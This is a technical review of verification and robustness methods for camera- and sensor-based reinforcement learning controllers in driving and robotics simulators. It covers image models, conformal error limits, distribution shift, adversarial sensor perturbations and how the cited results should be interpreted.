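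The middle column shows why the effort is worthwhile. As long as the measurement error never exceeds 0.1 m, the offset approaches 0.1 m and stays there however long the drive lasts. A smoothing certificate for the same constant error would shrink towards zero as the drive got longer.

In practice, many cells stay undecided. With 800 seconds of computing, the best splitting rule of Geng, Li and colleagues left 8% of the start set undecided for Cartpole and 56% for the braking car.

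### Why cameras are the hard part

A radar's sensor model can simply be the true distance plus or minus some error. No equation turns a car's position and speed into a camera picture, which also depends on the road surface, the other vehicle's paint and the light. A perturbation set around each picture does not solve this, since the proof first needs a model of which pictures go with which states. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out a further problem with limiting pixel changes. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a limit wide enough to include it would be useless.

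Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing equation.

| Substitute | What it assumes | Wrong readings it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| A network that draws the picture for each state | The drawn pictures match the real ones | Only variation built into the network |
| Geometric rules that move objects within a picture | The scene consists of separate objects with known motion | Unknown positions and angles of those objects |
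| A measured limit on the error of the perception network | Future runs resemble the measured ones | Any error of the measured kind, with a chosen probability |

Camera input also makes the calculated reachable sets too wide. Geng, Li and colleagues compared their calculated sets with sets built from thousands of simulated runs. Across four tasks, the image and policy networks caused between 67% and 78% of the excess width on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the braking car, the networks' share rose from 62% for the smallest sets of starting states to 84% for larger ones, because a wider set of states produces a much wider set of images.

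### A network that draws what the camera would see

Earlier studies used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which draws a picture from the state and some random numbers. The random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range of them corresponds to real conditions, and a wide range makes the proof loose. Geng, Li and colleagues removed the random numbers, so their network draws exactly one picture per state. To decide which pixels matter, they cover one patch of a picture at a time and measure how much the policy's action changes. Training then gives the pixels that matter most more weight and penalizes any difference between the policy's action on the drawn picture and its action on the simulator's picture.

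For the braking car, this narrowed the range of possible safety margins from 1.83 m with a GAN to 0.48 m on average. When the policy drove on the drawn pictures instead of those from the CARLA simulator, the car's path differed by 4.5% of the range of states, compared with less than 1% in the other three tasks. The certificates do not account for this difference.

Using one picture per state also assumes one lighting condition and a clean lens. The proof covers uncertainty about the car's starting position and brake strength, but not glare, fog or noise. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give the drawing network a few extra inputs for physical quantities such as lighting. The proof allows each of these inputs to take any value in a given range at every step, so the ranges define which conditions the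 certificate covers.

In another CARLA braking task, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then sets the brakes 20 times a second, using that estimate and the true speed. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and are divided into 10,000 cells.

| Version | Proved safe | Contains a failing run | Undecided | Computing time |
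|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, with an older GAN as the camera | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, with the new drawing network | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The failures mostly reflect the choice of starting states, because even full braking (7.9 m/s² in this model) comes too late from about 32% of them. The complete answer for the greyscale version is an advance, since an earlier verifier had left 38% of it undecided. In the colour version, nearly all the undecided cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

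More accurate perception made the proof harder. The most accurate perception network tested misjudged the distance by 0.17 m on average, and 10 cells could be verified with it in about 10 GPU-hours. A simpler network with an average error of 0.38 m allowed 120 cells. A manufacturer that wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate perception system for now.

These certificates do not yet extend to real roads, because the drawn pictures only approximate CARLA's, and CARLA's only approximate a real camera's. Akinwande and colleagues measured the first difference but did not prove a limit on its size, and they have not yet trained on real camera data.

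### Geometry instead of a learned picture

Estornell and colleagues avoid learned pictures altogether. They cut the scene into objects, such as the two links of a robot arm, and give each object a mask that marks its pixels. A known rule connects the state to the object's movement in the picture. If the first joint angle is between 40° and 45°, the image of the first link turns by the same amount. The method then works as follows:

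1. Convert the range of states into a range of rotations and shifts for each object.
2. Calculate upper and lower limits for every pixel of each object over that range.
3. Layer the objects over the background to get limits for the whole picture.
4. Pass these limits through the policy and the equations of motion to get the next reachable set.

Pixels near a moving edge cause most of the uncertainty, since the object may or may not cover them. The reachable sets are sound for the rendered scene, which cannot be guaranteed when a learned model generates the images.

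Estornell and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks: Cartpole, a pendulum, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. At 100 by 100 pixels, calculating the limits on the picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The sets were useful for several steps, but the gap between them and sampled runs widened with each step. For Acrobot, the gap widened faster at the highest resolution, although the policy for that resolution may also have behaved less predictably.

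The mathematics allows for changes in brightness and contrast, but the experiments only moved objects. The method might suit a robot cell with a few rigid parts against a plain background. A street is harder to divide in this way, and Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the perception network's parameters from coordinate transformations to obtain certified limits on the error in an estimated position and orientation.

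### Measuring the error with conformal prediction

The remaining option is to leave the camera unmodelled. Many machines have a perception network that reduces the picture to a few numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a controller that uses only those numbers. The proof can then treat the camera and network together as a sensor that reports the true value plus an error, and it needs only a limit on that error. This does not work directly for a policy that maps pixels straight to actions, although *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) develops probabilistic bounds for a manipulation policy of that type.

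*Conformal prediction* obtains the limit from data. Suppose a tester makes 99 calibration runs, notes the largest perception error in each, and accepts a miss rate of 5%. The limit is the error with rank

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

when the 99 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If the 95th smallest is 0.30 m, then the error in a new run stays within 0.30 m throughout, with a probability of at least 95%. The reason is simple. A new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the limit only if it takes one of the top five. The errors need not follow a normal distribution, and the network can be of any size. The only requirement is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probabilities.

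Taking only the largest error in each run makes 19 runs enough to get a finite limit. Setting a separate limit for each of 50 steps would mean dividing the 5% among them, leaving 0.1% per step and requiring at least 999 runs. The limit on the largest error also covers the whole run, unlike the datasheet rule in CARRL.

The 5% is an average over the sets of 99 runs the tester might have collected. About one set in twenty gives a limit with a true miss rate above 9%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version that also limits the chance of getting a set whose true miss rate is too high. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the tester would need to use the 98th smallest error as the limit instead of the 95th.

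A reachability calculation that uses the error limit produces a set that contains the whole run with 95% probability. A run that leaves this set does not necessarily end in a collision, but a guarantee that may fail in one run out of 20 is weak for a car. Reducing that rate to one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs.

### Error limits that depend on where the car is

When large errors cluster in a few places, a single error limit for the whole run is looser than necessary elsewhere. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR distances. The equations of motion come from an earlier project, whose verified car also drove in a real hallway. A perception network and a filter estimate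 how far the car is from its planned line, and most of the large errors occur near the corner. A hand-written rule always steers the car 15° left or right, so the study does not test reinforcement learning.

They simulated 4,000 runs of five seconds. A search algorithm used 1,000 of them to divide the track into up to nine regions and to split the 5% miss rate among those regions. They used another 1,000 runs to set the error limit for each region and the last 2,000 to test the result. The comparison method lets the limit vary with time instead of position. They also verified Mountain Car, in which a weak car relies on a camera and has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

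| | Racing car, by position | Racing car, by time | Mountain Car, by position | Mountain Car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Verification time | 212.5 h | 195.5 h | 256 h | 48 h |
| Test runs within the limits | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The racing car's reachable sets shrank by only 0.5%, although the proved distance to the nearest wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. Mountain Car's sets shrank by 21% but took more than five times as long to calculate. Geng, Waite and colleagues describe the sets as significantly smaller in both studies, but that fits only Mountain Car. The racing car's position-based limits held in more runs than necessary, so they could be tightened somewhat.

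Most of the computing time in the racing car proof comes from the steering rule. Whenever the estimated error could be either positive or negative, the car might steer either way, and the proof has to follow both branches. A braking policy causes the same difficulty near its switching distance. The researchers merged similar branches to keep at most 300. With a maximum of 25, the calculation took 49 hours, but the proved distance to the wall fell to 9 cm.

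### Separate proofs for bright and dark

Perception errors can depend on the brightness of the picture as well as the vehicle's position. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera pictures. It estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright pictures and 54% of dark ones.

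They divided positions and headings into 15 combinations and counted, separately for bright and dark pictures, how often TaxiNet mistook one combination for another. These frequencies, together with the steering rule and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, give the probability of moving from any combination to any other. The table shows the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline or its direction during two stretches of 20 steps. This assumes at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

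| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% |

Analysing all the pictures together would have overstated the risk in bright light tenfold and understated the risk in the dark by almost half.

Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for combining stretches in any order. If each stretch fails with a probability of at most ε, and the conditions needed for that bound still hold at the end of each stretch, then the probability of a failure anywhere in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light and ε = 1%, the limit is 9.6% after ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%, which gives a limit of 84% after five. In a second study, a racing car on a grid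 failed in up to 6.9% of runs with four right turns and 33.8% with four left turns, a difference that could help a designer decide what to investigate.

These guarantees are weaker than they may appear. The calculation treats the measured frequencies as exact, with no margin for the limited number of pictures. It also draws a new perception error at every step, although a patch of glare can cause the same mistake for several seconds. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high failure probabilities with scepticism because the models are so coarse.

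### When deployment no longer resembles calibration

All the conformal guarantees depend on new runs being like the calibration runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues blurred the camera pictures in Mountain Car and described this as a distribution shift. The perception network had not seen blurred pictures in training, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can make up for a network that was not trained on the test conditions, but it does not test what happens when the blur appears only after calibration.

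Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested that case on real driving images. An object detector gives each possible object a score and reports those above a threshold. They used a method related to conformal prediction to set the threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. With a single threshold for all types of weather, it missed 25% in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Fog is likely to be a problem more generally, since *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) identifies fog density and a low sun as the weather factors that affect detection most.

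Calibrating separately for each condition restored the limit, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture, too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive. Taylor and colleagues also note that the system has to know the current weather, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

Another response is to widen the limit in advance. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) plans around pedestrians and other vehicles using robust conformal prediction, which allows for any shift up to a chosen size. In the simplest version, the size is the largest change in the probability of any event. If this is at most 3 percentage points, a limit with a 2% miss rate on the calibration data still has a miss rate of at most 5% after the shift. With 99 runs, that limit is the 98th smallest error. For a shift of 5 points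 or more, no finite limit can guarantee a 5% miss rate, however many runs there are. A change from clear weather to dense fog could easily be larger than that.

Rahaman and colleagues therefore keep the shift small by generating new calibration data as conditions change. They measure a condition such as traffic density or visibility, use a generative model to produce matching data, and widen the limit only to account for the model's inaccuracy. They tested this in a simulator of moving crowds, with errors in predicted movements rather than sensor readings. Applying the method to a camera in fog would require a generative model that imitates fog well enough and a trustworthy estimate of the model's error.

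The 95% figure applies only to runs of the same kind as the calibration runs, and an attacker who controls a sensor can push the error over the limit in every run. Protection requires a hard limit on what the attacker can change. If tampering can shift the estimated distance by at most 0.2 m, adding this to the 0.30 m from calibration gives a total error limit of 0.50 m. A Lipschitz network like that of Nie and colleagues could provide such a limit for small changes to the input, but a forged satellite signal can shift a car's estimated position by any distance. Tampering also steers the machine into states that may not have occurred in the calibration runs, where even the ordinary error could exceed 0.30 m.

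## Experiments in driving simulators

The tests of CARRL and CROP each include a small driving task in which the policy receives a short list of positions and speeds instead of a camera image. The simulator supplies the correct values, and the researchers add an error of a chosen size.

### Steering around a pedestrian

Everett and colleagues simulated a small robotic vehicle that heads for a goal at a constant 1 m/s while another agent walks straight towards its own goal without giving way. At each step, the vehicle can only turn, by one of 11 angles spaced 6° apart between 30° left and 30° right. A Q-value network with two layers of 64 units chooses the angle using the goal, the sizes of both agents, and the other agent's position and velocity. They trained the network only on correct readings. In the tests, only the other agent's position was wrong, by up to 23 cm in each direction under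 a deliberate attack and up to 50 cm under random noise. They ran 100 trials for each of five random seeds at every setting.

Collisions increased sharply with larger errors when the vehicle drove without CARRL, but CARRL reduced them as its assumed error ε increased. The reward improved up to an assumed error of about 10 cm but dropped significantly beyond about 20 cm. With an assumed error of 2 m, the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though every reading was correct. This is partly because the bounds are looser, and partly because very cautious steering takes the vehicle into situations it rarely met in training, where its Q-values are unreliable.

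The drop beyond 20 cm limits which sensors the method suits. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, 20 cm corresponds to a sensor with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the interval has to cover 100 successive readings, the standard deviation must be below 6 cm.

Random noise creates a similar conflict. If the noise is spread evenly over ±50 cm in each direction, a valid certificate needs an ε of 50 cm, which already makes the vehicle too cautious. With an ε of 20 cm, only 16% of readings have both coordinates inside the assumed interval. Everett and colleagues found that the best setting for random noise was smaller than the largest possible error. The vehicle's good results at such a setting are empirical, because the certificate does not apply to most of its decisions.

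The attack may also have been too easy to withstand. It pushed each reading in the direction that would make the ordinary policy take its worst action, without accounting for CARRL's different way of choosing actions. As with Sun and colleagues' smoothed policies, an attack adapted to the defence could plausibly do more damage than these tests recorded.

CARRL is fast enough for real-time control. A decision took 1.85 ms on average with CARRL and 0.30 ms without it, both on a desktop processor. At ten decisions a second, the calculation would take less than 2% of the available time. Everett and colleagues also tried a slower method with tighter bounds, which chose the same action as the faster one in more than 99% of steps for ε below 10 cm. Tighter bounds would therefore change little when sensor errors are small, although they might help with poor sensors.

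A simpler defence is to treat the other agent as larger than it is. In the two situations that Everett and colleagues examined, this was even more pessimistic than CARRL's bound, giving every action a lower value. CARRL also reduced collisions with an agent that deliberately steered towards the vehicle, because assuming a position error makes the vehicle keep its distance. The certificate does not cover that case, because the sensor readings are correct and the other agent's behaviour has changed instead.

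### The same rule on a balancing task

Cartpole is a much simpler test, with four inputs, two actions and a network with two layers of four units each. An attack that changed every input by up to 0.075 reduced the ordinary policy's score from 200, the highest possible, to 105. With an assumed error of 0.1, CARRL scored 200 under the same attack. The certificate also applied, because the assumed error was larger than the actual error.

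The attack shifted the cart's measured position by up to 7.5 cm and the pole's measured angle by up to 4.3°. A run ends when the pole leans by more than 12°, so the error in the angle could reach over a third of that limit. Random noise of up to 0.5, or almost 29° in the angle, did less harm and left the ordinary policy with a score of 145. Unlike independent noise, an attack can keep pushing the pole in the same direction.

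Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on images with a displaced object. In Pong, the attacker moved the ball down by up to 7 pixels. CARRL considered every position the ball could have been moved from, at most eight, so it could find the exact minimum Q-value for each action. The reward was highest when the assumed shift roughly matched the real one. A displaced object resembles the error from a misaligned camera more than a slight change in every pixel's brightness does. However, the method has to identify which pixels belong to the object, which is far easier in Pong than on a street.

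### Nine methods on a simulated highway

Wu and colleagues used a simulator called Highway, in which a car can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or keep its current lane and speed. The observation has five rows, which describe the car and the vehicles closest to it. Each row contains two numbers for position, two for velocity, and a 1 as a marker. The reward favours driving fast, staying in the rightmost lane, and avoiding crashes.

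They compared nine methods:

- standard training
- three methods that add random noise or attacks to the observations during training
- one that adds random noise to the network's weights
- two versions of the penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed for policies whose output changes sharply
- RadialRL, which trains on an upper bound for the worst-case error in the Q-values
- CARRL

With little smoothing noise, CARRL had an advantage in all three kinds of certificate, one for single actions and two for total reward. With a lot of noise, RadialRL had the highest certified rewards, while one version of Zhang and colleagues' method kept its actions stable over a wide range of noise levels. Covering larger errors requires more smoothing noise, so a designer has to decide how large an error to cover before choosing a method.

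Wu and colleagues also attacked the policies. The rewards under attack never fell below the certified bounds, and for RadialRL and CARRL with heavy smoothing noise, the rewards stayed well above the bounds. As in Kumar and colleagues' tests, the gap could come from weak attacks or loose bounds.

The certificates cover very short drives. One uses 10,000 noisy runs of up to 30 decisions each and allows an error of up to ε at every step. An error of ε at all 30 steps shifts the normal curve by ε√30/σ, or about 5.5ε/σ. Once ε exceeds roughly 0.63σ, the bound depends on the worst 0.03% of runs, and 10,000 runs are too few to estimate that, so no policy can get a useful certificate.

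The proof for this bound also assumes that the errors do not depend on the smoothing noise. A misaligned radar breaks this assumption because its position error grows with distance, which depends on how the car responded to earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues' proof allows for such errors and leads to the same formula, so the numbers should still hold.

Wu and colleagues limited the other reward certificate, which searches through possible sequences of actions, to 10 decisions. With five actions to choose from at each decision, there are almost 10 million possible sequences over 10 decisions and about 10²¹ over 30. The result applies to only one starting situation.

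Its confidence level is also lower than it seems. Each state the search examines has a 95% chance of a correct certificate, so the chance that all of them are correct is 60% for 10 states and below 1% for 100. Raising the level to 99.5% per state would bring the chance for 10 states back to 95% and increase the sampling margin by only about a third.

Smoothing a decision with 10,000 noisy copies is much slower than CARRL's calculation. It took 2 to 9 seconds in the tests on Atari games, depending on how busy the server was. A car at 60 km/h travels 33 m in 2 seconds. The smaller Highway network should be faster. A controller could also use fewer copies, but that would reduce the certified radius.

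### Certifying safety instead of reward

A guaranteed reward is only indirect evidence of safety. In CARRL's pedestrian task, reaching the goal adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 0.25. Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and collides in the other 40% earns an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A proof that the average reward is at least 0.5 would therefore not rule out collisions in 40% of runs. Highway's reward has the same weakness because it also includes points for speed and lane choice.

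Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, therefore separate the two aims. Their policies maximize reward on correct observations, subject to safety constraints, and the certificate concerns safety when an attacker changes the input. The paper defines safety in terms of the true state, since whether two cars collide depends on where they are, not on the image. The CARLA braking proof of Akinwande and colleagues also concerns safety, but covers a range of distances and speeds instead of manipulated images.

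The method of Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik assumes that the true state is known during training, which is easy to arrange in a simulator and possible on a test track with accurate reference sensors. It also assumes that the current state and the action fully determine the next state. This is reasonable for a car approaching a parked vehicle on a dry road, but a certificate for busy traffic would also have to cover the choices of other drivers, which the car cannot predict.

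### Adversarial training without a certificate

Most work on robust driving policies offers no proof of robustness. Researchers typically train the policy against an adversary and then report how often it succeeds under attack. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The car's speed is at most 15 m/s, and the policy controls only its acceleration. The policy's inputs are the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles.

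A second network acts as the adversary:

1. It receives the correct observation and picks an acceleration that might lead to a crash.
2. A search of 50 small steps looks for a false observation that brings the policy's output close to that acceleration. No input may change by more than ε.
3. The car acts on the false observation.
4. The adversary earns a point only if the car collides.

In earlier work, the adversary's reward was usually the negative of the car's, so the adversary could succeed by merely slowing the car down. Fan and colleagues call their version "general-sum" because the two rewards no longer cancel out. They also add two limits to the car's training, which keep the estimated collision risk low on correct readings and the actions for true and false readings similar. Both limits apply to averages over the training data, so a rare reading could still cause a large change in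 the action.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car completed the turn without a collision.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC, a standard method | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| DARRL, earlier adversarial training | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
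| Fan and colleagues' method | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

At the two larger attack sizes, the new method was clearly better than standard training. Fan and colleagues report that its success rates were 30.1% and 27.9% higher than DARRL's in relative terms, or 17 and 19 percentage points. DARRL's result at ε = 0.03 varied by about 23 points between repetitions, which makes that comparison uncertain. At ε = 0.01, three of the other methods in the table did slightly better than the new one.

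The new method and DARRL both did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. This is odd, because an attacker who may change each input by up to 0.05 can also make every smaller change. If the same trained policy was tested against both attacks, the larger attack must have missed some of the most damaging errors, and the true success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5%. If a separate policy was trained for each attack size, the two columns describe different policies. A certificate cannot have this problem, because a guarantee for the larger set of changes also covers the smaller one.

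Even the best policy crashed in about a quarter of the runs at ε = 0.03 and an eighth at 0.05. The perfect score without an attack is weak evidence about rare failures, because Fan and colleagues used only 200 test runs per evaluation, and zero collisions in that many runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.5%.

When Fan and colleagues slightly altered individual observations, TD3's actions changed least among the methods they compared with their own. Yet TD3 completed only 5% of turns under the strongest attack. It already performed poorly on correct readings, with a success rate of 74%, so instability may not be the main cause. A policy can be stable and still choose bad actions, which a certificate that the action stays the same would not reveal.

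*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) also uses an unprotected left turn in SUMO. It trains the adversary and the driving policy in alternating phases so that the policy does not adapt to one fixed attack. Its method, "criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning", is also abbreviated CARRL, but it is unrelated to Everett and colleagues' method and provides no certificate.

### A safety guarantee that needs correct distances

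He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, call their approach robust reinforcement learning "with safety guarantees". They train a highway policy against an adversary that alters the observations and the behaviour of the surroundings. The guarantee comes from a separate rule, the safety mask, which sets the probability of dangerous actions to zero.

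The mask uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from Intel that calculates how far apart two cars must be for the rear one to stop in time if the front one brakes. It then applies these rules:

- If the car in front is too close, the policy may not accelerate.
- If the car behind is too close, the policy may not slow down.
- If a car in the next lane is too close, the policy may not move into that lane.

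In SUMO, the masked policy had no collisions in light, normal or dense traffic, with or without an attack. In normal traffic, a policy trained with SAC had almost 15 times as many collisions under attack as without it. The masked policy also completed all its merges from a slip road, but that test had only 100 runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

The mask can prevent collisions only if it receives the correct distance and speed of every nearby vehicle. Suppose the safe distance is 40 m and the car in front is 38 m away. If the sensor reports 41 m, the mask allows the autonomous vehicle to accelerate. Now suppose the front car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 56 m to stop. If the sensor reports 31 m/s, the calculated stopping distance is 60 m, and the required gap is almost 4 m too short. If the sensor misses the front car altogether, the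 mask will not intervene to avoid it.

The mask still depends on this assumption, even though the runs under attack were collision-free. If the mask received the same false readings as the policy, the results are empirical and apply only to the attacks tested. If it received the correct readings, the car would need a second set of sensors that the attack could not reach. If the sensor error has a known limit, a mask could add that limit to the required distance, plus a margin for errors in speed. The 3 m error would then do no harm, but the car would keep larger gaps, which might make it harder to merge in dense traffic.

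The rules also leave a gap when every reading is correct. If the cars in front and behind are both too close, the mask forbids both accelerating and slowing down. If the neighbouring lanes are also occupied, the car can only keep its speed, even if the car in front starts to brake. The policy's only braking action is a gentle 2 m/s², which takes 306 m to stop a car from 35 m/s. He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future research.

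### How large the errors are in metres

An error limit means little to an engineer without a unit.

| Test | Error size | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL, pedestrian | 0.23 | 23 cm in each direction |
| CARRL, Cartpole | 0.075 | 7.5 cm, 7.5 cm/s, 4.3° and 4.3°/s |
| CARRL, Pong | 7 | 7 pixels, or 3% of the picture's height |
| CROP, Highway | 0.05, the error assumed for CARRL | Scale not stated |
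| Fan and colleagues, left turn | 0.01 to 0.05 | Scale not stated |

The interpretation of Fan and colleagues' results depends heavily on the missing scale. If the inputs are in metres and metres per second, an ε of 0.05 is only 5 cm or 5 cm/s, and standard policies fail almost every time under errors smaller than those in the pedestrian test. If the inputs are scaled so that 1 means 100 m for distance and the top speed of 15 m/s for speed, the same ε is 5 m or 0.75 m/s. Failure under a coordinated error of 5 m is much less surprising, and an 87% success rate would be impressive.

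In Highway, the L2 limit ε applies to all 25 numbers together, so if every number has the same error, that error can be at most ε/5. The limit also combines errors in position with errors in speed, so changing the unit of either changes which readings the certificate covers.

### What the simulators leave out

Real perception systems sometimes miss a vehicle or report one that does not exist. The attacks in the pedestrian and left-turn tests can only change the numbers for vehicles already on the list. The Highway certificates allow any number to change, including the marker in each row. If missing a vehicle changes its marker from 1 to 0, the error is at least 1 at every step. With the largest smoothing noise tested, 1.0, the certificate for 30 decisions covers errors only up to about 0.63, so it does not cover a vehicle that stays undetected throughout the run.

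Delay can also make a correct reading wrong. If two cars approach each other at 15 m/s each, a delay of 0.1 s makes the measured distance 3 m too long. CARRL's reward began to fall at an assumed error of about 20 cm, and at this closing speed a delay of 7 ms is enough to cause an error of that size. A controller can correct for a known delay by predicting where the other car is now, but some error remains if the delay varies or the other car brakes.

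Weather is another omission. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) lists rain, fog, lens flare and tunnel exits as causes of sensor errors, but simulates them by adding normally distributed noise to LiDAR readings. Across 500 traffic scenarios, policies trained to predict danger earned more reward and had fewer safety violations than ordinary ones at low to moderate noise levels. These results may not carry over to real fog, which can hide distant objects completely or produce reflections where there is nothing, and which affects neighbouring readings together.

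The vehicles are also simplified. The vehicle in the pedestrian test changes direction instantly, and He and colleagues' mask treats a lane change as instantaneous, with a larger safety distance to compensate. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) tests lane-keeping for snowy roads in the more detailed CARLA simulator. It relies on repeated runs and offers no proof, and although the routes vary, the policies are trained and tested on the same four maps.

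## Experiments in simulated robot and factory tasks

A camera above a workbench can shift slightly when its mount loosens or its housing warms up. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich limit how far such a shift can change a robot arm's commands. Their policy learns by imitating demonstrations, but their way of measuring the limit would also work for reinforcement learning.

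### A camera that drifts out of place

The arm works in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. In the main task, it puts a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closes the drawer. It uses images from a fixed camera and one on its wrist. The researchers move only the fixed camera, by up to 1 mm along and 1° around each axis.

Bounds become very loose when a range of pictures has to pass through a large image network. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the ranges out of that network:

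1. A large image network with frozen weights turns the two pictures into 1,024 numbers.
2. A single layer, also frozen by this stage, compresses them to 32 numbers.
3. A small network combines these with the arm's own position and a code for the task, and produces the next ten commands.
4. The researchers move the camera at random and record how much the 32 numbers change. In about 95% of situations, none of them changes by more than 0.24.
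5. During training, they pass the whole range of ±0.24 through the small network and penalize the width of the resulting range of commands.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. The researchers took 200 starting situations, drew one random camera position for each, and recorded the largest change in any command over 16 moments of the task. The 199th smallest of these values is a limit that holds for a new run with 99% probability. The table gives medians over three training runs, in the robot's command units rather than millimetres or degrees.

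| Training | Limit from sampled camera positions | Limit from passing whole ranges through the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 937 |
| Penalty for reacting differently to shifted pictures | 0.201 | 962 |
| Deliberate attacks on the 32 numbers | 0.138 | 687 |
| Penalty on the range of commands | 0.111 | 1.9 |

The right-hand column covers every combination of the 32 numbers within the measured change, so it is closer to the worst-case proofs for Q-value networks. It is far too large to be useful for three of the four training methods, and even with the new penalty it is about 17 times the sampled limit. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the sampled limit as their main result and use the ranges only to help train a policy for which that limit is small.

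The 99% figure applies to camera positions drawn at random from the permitted box, whereas a real camera that has drifted stays in one position. The chance that a random draw puts all six coordinates in the outer tenth of their ranges is one in a million, so the limit could fail every time at such a position without contradicting the guarantee. The limit also applies only to commands compared at moments chosen in advance. It does not account for how an altered command moves the arm to a new position and so changes the next picture.

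In a fresh set of runs, the three policies trained with the new penalty completed the drawer task 86% to 88% of the time with the camera in its original position and 92% to 98% of the time after it was moved. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the apparent improvement is probably due to chance.

### Smaller changes in action, fewer completed tasks

A policy that always gave the same command would have a limit of zero and never complete a task. To exclude such policies, Huang and colleagues required a success rate of at least 85%, both with and without the camera shift. They applied this rule to all ten tasks and compared their method with a policy trained on randomly shifted and rotated pictures. The table shows results for five tasks and the average for all ten. Its success rates were measured without the camera shift.

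| Task | Success, comparison policy | Success, new penalty | Limit, comparison policy | Limit, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book into a caddy | 96% | 96% | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| Bowl into the drawer | 98% | 94% | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Two mugs onto plates | 68% | 42% | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| Soup and sauce into a basket | 60% | 30% | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| Soup and cheese into a basket | 78% | 48% | 0.430 | 0.084 |
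| Average of all ten tasks | 67% | 59% | 0.182 | 0.098 |

The new method passes the 85% rule on three tasks and the comparison policy passes it on one, which Huang and colleagues present as an advantage. But the new penalty reduced success by an average of about 9 percentage points across all ten tasks. The limit shrank most on the soup and cheese task, where success fell from 78% to 48%, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the policy responding too little to its observations. The book task shows that the loss is avoidable in some cases.

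The camera shift did almost no harm. The comparison policy's average success rate was 67% with or without it. A guarantee against larger shifts would be more useful, but it would have to cover a wider range of the 32 numbers. Applying the penalty to all 1,024 numbers, without compression, produced policies that succeeded in at most half of their runs, and stricter targets reduced success to zero.

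### Robots sharing a warehouse floor

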